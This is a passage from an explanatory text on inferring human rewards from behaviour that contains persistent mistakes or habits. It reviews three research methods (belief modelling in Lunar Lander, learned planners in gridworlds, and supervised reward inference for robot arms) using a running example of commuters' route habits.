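The observer can also get the missing information by watching people in tasks whose rewards are already known. Suppose a courier company pays the cyclist so well for speed that nothing else about the ride matters to her. If she still turns left at the bakery, the second row's planner is wrong, because it would have turned right. So is the fourth row's, which would have taken the slowest turnings almost everywhere. A paid ride to a different address rules out the third row's planner, which would have taken her to the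 office again. The habit is the only explanation left, so the observer can stop counting left turns at the bakery as evidence of what she likes.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the observer has assumed two things that behaviour can't establish: that she wanted the money, and that she chooses the same way when nobody is paying her.

### A game that seems slower than it is

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, used this approach for people with false beliefs about how a machine's controls work. In their model, a person follows the maximum-causal-entropy policy with one change:

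Q(s, a) = average of r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) over the next states s′ that *she expects*.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) averages over the states that would really follow an action. The person's belief stays the same throughout, so a single false belief can account for thousands of wrong moves.

To estimate the belief, Reddy and colleagues fit it together with a separate Q for each task by minimising

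−Σ log π(a | s) + (ρ/2) × Σ (gap between the two sides of the Q equation)².

The first sum is small when the model predicts the person's actions well. The second sum keeps each Q consistent with the known reward and with one shared belief, and ρ sets how strictly it does so.

One training task is not enough, because if a person always heads for the same target, the observer can explain any action by supposing she thinks it leads straight there. With several targets, the observer has to find one belief that explains all her actions. Reddy and colleagues also tried allowing only beliefs in which the person expects each button to have an effect that one of the buttons really has, which helped when her confusion was the same everywhere.

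They tested reward inference on a seven-by-seven grid with a simulated user whose buttons were scrambled, so that she might press "left" to go down. Ordinary IRL, which assumed she knew the controls, failed to learn useful rewards from her demonstrations. The same method recovered accurate rewards once it used her beliefs about the controls, learned from other tasks. Estimating her beliefs and the reward together from the same demonstrations did better than chance but much worse than learning her beliefs first, as we would expect from the theorem.

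The human study used the spacecraft-landing game Lunar Lander, with nine landing sites. The 12 participants each played 45 episodes with assistance and 45 without. The researchers represented a player's belief as a mixture of 100 random settings of the game's physics. In the best-fitting beliefs, the game ran more slowly than it did in reality, and players did seem to underestimate gravity, often crashing into the ground.

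The assistance inferred where a player expected each action to take the spacecraft, then carried out the action that would actually bring it closest to that point. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less often with assistance (p < 0.0001 for both). They also switched between controls more freely, performing 84 actions a minute instead of 18. Asked on a seven-point scale whether the game had carried out their intended actions, they gave an average of 5.25 with assistance and 2.75 without.

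These large effects are only indirect evidence about the players' beliefs. The assistance also cut the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which might make it easier to land whatever the player believes. The study did not compare this assistance with a version that only slowed the game down. It also did not infer any rewards, because the researchers had told the players what to aim for.

The players also seem to have shared the false belief. Reddy and colleagues trained each participant's assistance on earlier participants' play, then confirmed that using the participant's own play gave the same result. A shared belief is easier to learn, so it remains unclear how well the method would work for errors that differ from person to person.

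### Learning the whole planner

A person may err in ways that nobody has thought to model. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner itself in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They used a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers approximate the repeated updates of value iteration. Given a map and a reward function, it predicts the probability of every action in every state. An observer can also use it to infer the reward, by adjusting the reward until the predicted actions match the observed ones.

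Their first algorithm uses known rewards:

1. Train the network to predict behaviour in tasks with known rewards.
2. Hold the network fixed, and adjust the reward in each new task until the predictions fit.

The second does without them:

1. Train the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent.
2. Use it to make a first estimate of the reward in each task.
3. Adjust the network and all the rewards together.

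Both algorithms assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. That assumption doesn't rule out the reversed pair, in which the person seeks the worst outcome under the opposite reward. The first algorithm rules it out by using tasks whose rewards are known, and the second by starting from a model of near-optimal planning. When Shah and colleagues left out that starting point, a machine using the inferred rewards collected only 2.6% of the available reward.

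They tested the algorithms on 14-by-14 grids with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. The simulated demonstrators had one of five biases. Two kinds put too much weight on immediate rewards, one without foreseeing its own temptation and the other planning around it. A third was short-sighted, and the last two were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. The first algorithm had 7,000 policies with known rewards and had to infer the rewards behind another 1,000. The score is the share of the available reward that an optimal planner collects when it uses the inferred reward. Averaged over the five biases, the scores were:

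| Method | Bias only | Bias and Boltzmann noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on an optimal agent | 86% | 55% |
| Network trained on a Boltzmann agent | 75% | 84% |
| First algorithm (known rewards) | 87% | 93% |
| Second algorithm (no known rewards) | 87% | 85% |
| Exact planner that ignores the bias | 95% | 56% |

Without noise, the demonstrators repeat their mistakes, so the first column is the better test of persistent errors. In that column, learning the bias did almost no better than assuming optimality with the same network. An exact planner that ignored the bias did much better than either. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality works because a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, however odd the route. A habit that keeps someone away from the best square would be a harder test. The short-sighted demonstrators came closest to having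 such a habit, and the exact planner's lowest score in the first column, 87.5%, was on them.

Known rewards helped most when the demonstrators were both biased and noisy. But Shah and colleagues judged that the gains from learning a planner were small compared with the losses from using an approximate one. For demonstrators who made no mistakes, the exact planner scored 98% and the first algorithm 87%.

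Even a perfect version of this network would have trouble with individual habits, because it is still an independent-error model that assigns one policy to each reward function. Trained on the town of 1,000 commuters who each chose a route once, it would infer that anyone who took A every day preferred A, and it would be wrong about 107 of the 195 people who did.

### From trajectories straight to rewards

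*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) leaves out the planner and learns to predict the reward directly from behaviour. For each training task, its method, SRI, needs recorded trajectories and a set of states labelled with their true rewards. The labelled states should cover those that a machine might visit when it later learns to earn the inferred reward, and they don't have to come from the trajectories.

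SRI trains two networks together. The task encoder, f, reads all the trajectories for a task and condenses them into a list of numbers. The reward model, g, combines that list with a single state s and predicts the reward there. Training minimises the average of

(g(s, f(τ₁, …, τ_N)) − R(s))²,

where τ₁ to τ_N are the trajectories. The encoder runs only once per task, while the much smaller calculation for each state can run millions of times as the machine practises.

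SRI does not multiply probabilities over steps, so it does not have to assume that errors are independent. Its encoder reads the whole record and can learn from the training data that a repeated action adds no information about preferences. In the town of commuters, suppose SRI trains on four-day records from people whose preferences the researchers know. Of the 195 people who took route A on all four days, 88 prefer A, so the records support a 0.45 probability that such a person prefers A, which is correct for people who chose once. Since each preference is worth one unit, the predicted reward for B is about 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 units higher than for A.

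### The best possible guess

The prediction of 0.1 is an average because minimising squared error produces averages. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that the average reward is enough to choose the best policy when the right reward is uncertain. A policy's expected total reward is a sum of rewards, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the policy that earns the most under the average reward also earns the most on average across the possible rewards.

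Small errors in the prediction do limited damage. If it is within δ of the correct average in every state, the total for any policy is wrong by at most

δ × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ / (1 − γ).

The machine may overestimate the value of the policy it picks by up to δ / (1 − γ) and underestimate the value of the best policy by the same amount, so the policy it picks is worse than the best one by at most 2δ / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, that is 0.2. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that δ shrinks towards zero as the number of training tasks grows.

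The proof has demanding conditions. The networks must be able to represent the correct answer, and training must find the best possible fit. The labelled states must cover everywhere the machine could go. The trajectories and rewards in training must come from the same distribution as those in use.

Even when all of this holds, the behaviour limits how good the result can be. In the town, a machine that used SRI's answer would choose route B for all 195 people. This is wrong for the 88 who prefer A, but no method could do better when everyone's records are identical.

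### Robot arms that circle the wrong place

The main experiments used two tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In one, the arm has to reach a goal, and in the other it has to carry an object there. Schwarzer and colleagues designed demonstrations that were wrong in consistent ways. In the hardest kind, the arm circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace from the goal. In another kind, a gesture, the arm reached towards the goal but never picked up the object.

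They scored the final policies by how much of the distance to the goal they closed, averaged over each episode. A score of 0 means no progress and a negative score means moving away. With 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled states for each, the results were:

| Task | Demonstration | SRI | Best imitation method | Policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Circling the wrong place | 0.93 | −0.93 | 0.96 |
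| Carry | Circling the wrong place | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Carry | Gesture | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

The imitation methods, which included behavioural cloning and adversarial IRL, had no access to tasks with known rewards. Their failure shows that copying these demonstrations does not work, but it does not show that SRI is the best way to use the extra data.

SRI also needed a lot of that data. With 80 training tasks instead of 1,280, its score with the circling demonstrations fell from 0.93 to 0.81 for reaching and from 0.78 to 0.50 for carrying. With 80 tasks and only 100 labelled states per task, the scores were 0.50 and 0.02. Most failures occurred because the predicted reward could be wrongly high in regions without labelled states, and the arm learned to exploit those errors. A version that predicted the position of the goal instead of a reward scored 0.93 for reaching with 80 tasks,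 but it requires researchers to know in advance that a position is enough to describe what the person wants.

For a fairer comparison, Schwarzer and colleagues reran Shah and colleagues' gridworld test, using 5,000 tasks for training and 2,000 for checking progress. SRI matched or beat the first algorithm for all 12 kinds of demonstrator and came close to the highest possible score. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that SRI does better because it never has to learn an accurate planner and then work backwards through it. But in this test SRI received each demonstrator's complete policy rather than a record of behaviour, so the result doesn't show how well it handles repeated actions.

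In both sets of experiments, everyone in a given training set made the same kind of mistake. If every arm circles the point opposite its goal, SRI only has to learn to infer the opposite point. If half the arms did this and half circled the goal itself, each demonstration would be consistent with two equally likely goals. Individual habits are closer to this second case, and telling the two goals apart would require other evidence about the person.

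### Training on people without habits

SRI does not rely on the independence assumption, but it can learn persistent mistakes only if its training data contains them. Researchers usually know a person's reward because they set the task, and the task is often new to that person. Someone who has never walked through a town has no habitual route, so she may well make a new choice every morning.

Suppose SRI trains on 1,000 newcomers like this, 100 of whom prefer A. About 60 of those 100 take A four times in a row, and hardly any of the other 900 do. SRI would correctly learn that four trips by A almost always mean a preference for A. The table shows what it would then conclude about the established commuters, for whom the right answer is 0.45:

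| Training commuters | Share who prefer A | Probability of preferring A after four trips by A |
|---|---|---|
| Chose once | 10% | 0.45 |
| Choose afresh every morning | 10% | 0.997 |
| Chose once | 50% | 0.88 |

The second row shows the same mistake as that of the observer who assumed independent errors. SRI did not assume this, but it learned from people whose errors were independent.

The result in the third row has a different cause. The training commuters have the right habits, but the researchers assigned preferences evenly, and SRI learned that even split too. Reddy and colleagues' method is less prone to this problem because it learns only how people act for a given reward. The observer can then combine that with a separate estimate of how common each reward is.

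All three methods depend on mistakes carrying over from one task to another. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and think people probably have different biases in different tasks because they use rules of thumb specific to each. Reddy and colleagues assume that a false belief stays fixed, which they consider reasonable for someone who has had some practice with a machine but still finds it hard to control. A beginner's beliefs may change between the training tasks and the task that matters.

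The published experiments can't show how serious the problem is when people give the demonstrations, because both Shah and colleagues and Schwarzer and colleagues used only simulated demonstrators, whose biases were the same in training and testing.

Schwarzer and colleagues also suggest observing people in everyday life and asking others to label the goals or rewards of the people observed. This would capture more natural habits, but the labelers could make lasting errors too, like the raters who all misread the same log.

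The most relevant training task for a commuter would take place on her own streets and pay her for every minute saved. If she kept to her old route, the observer would learn that it was a habit. But a payment large enough for the observer to be certain of her reward might also make her reconsider the route, as the Tube strike did for some Londoners. She would then appear to have no habit, and the observer would go back to interpreting her unpaid trips as free choices.
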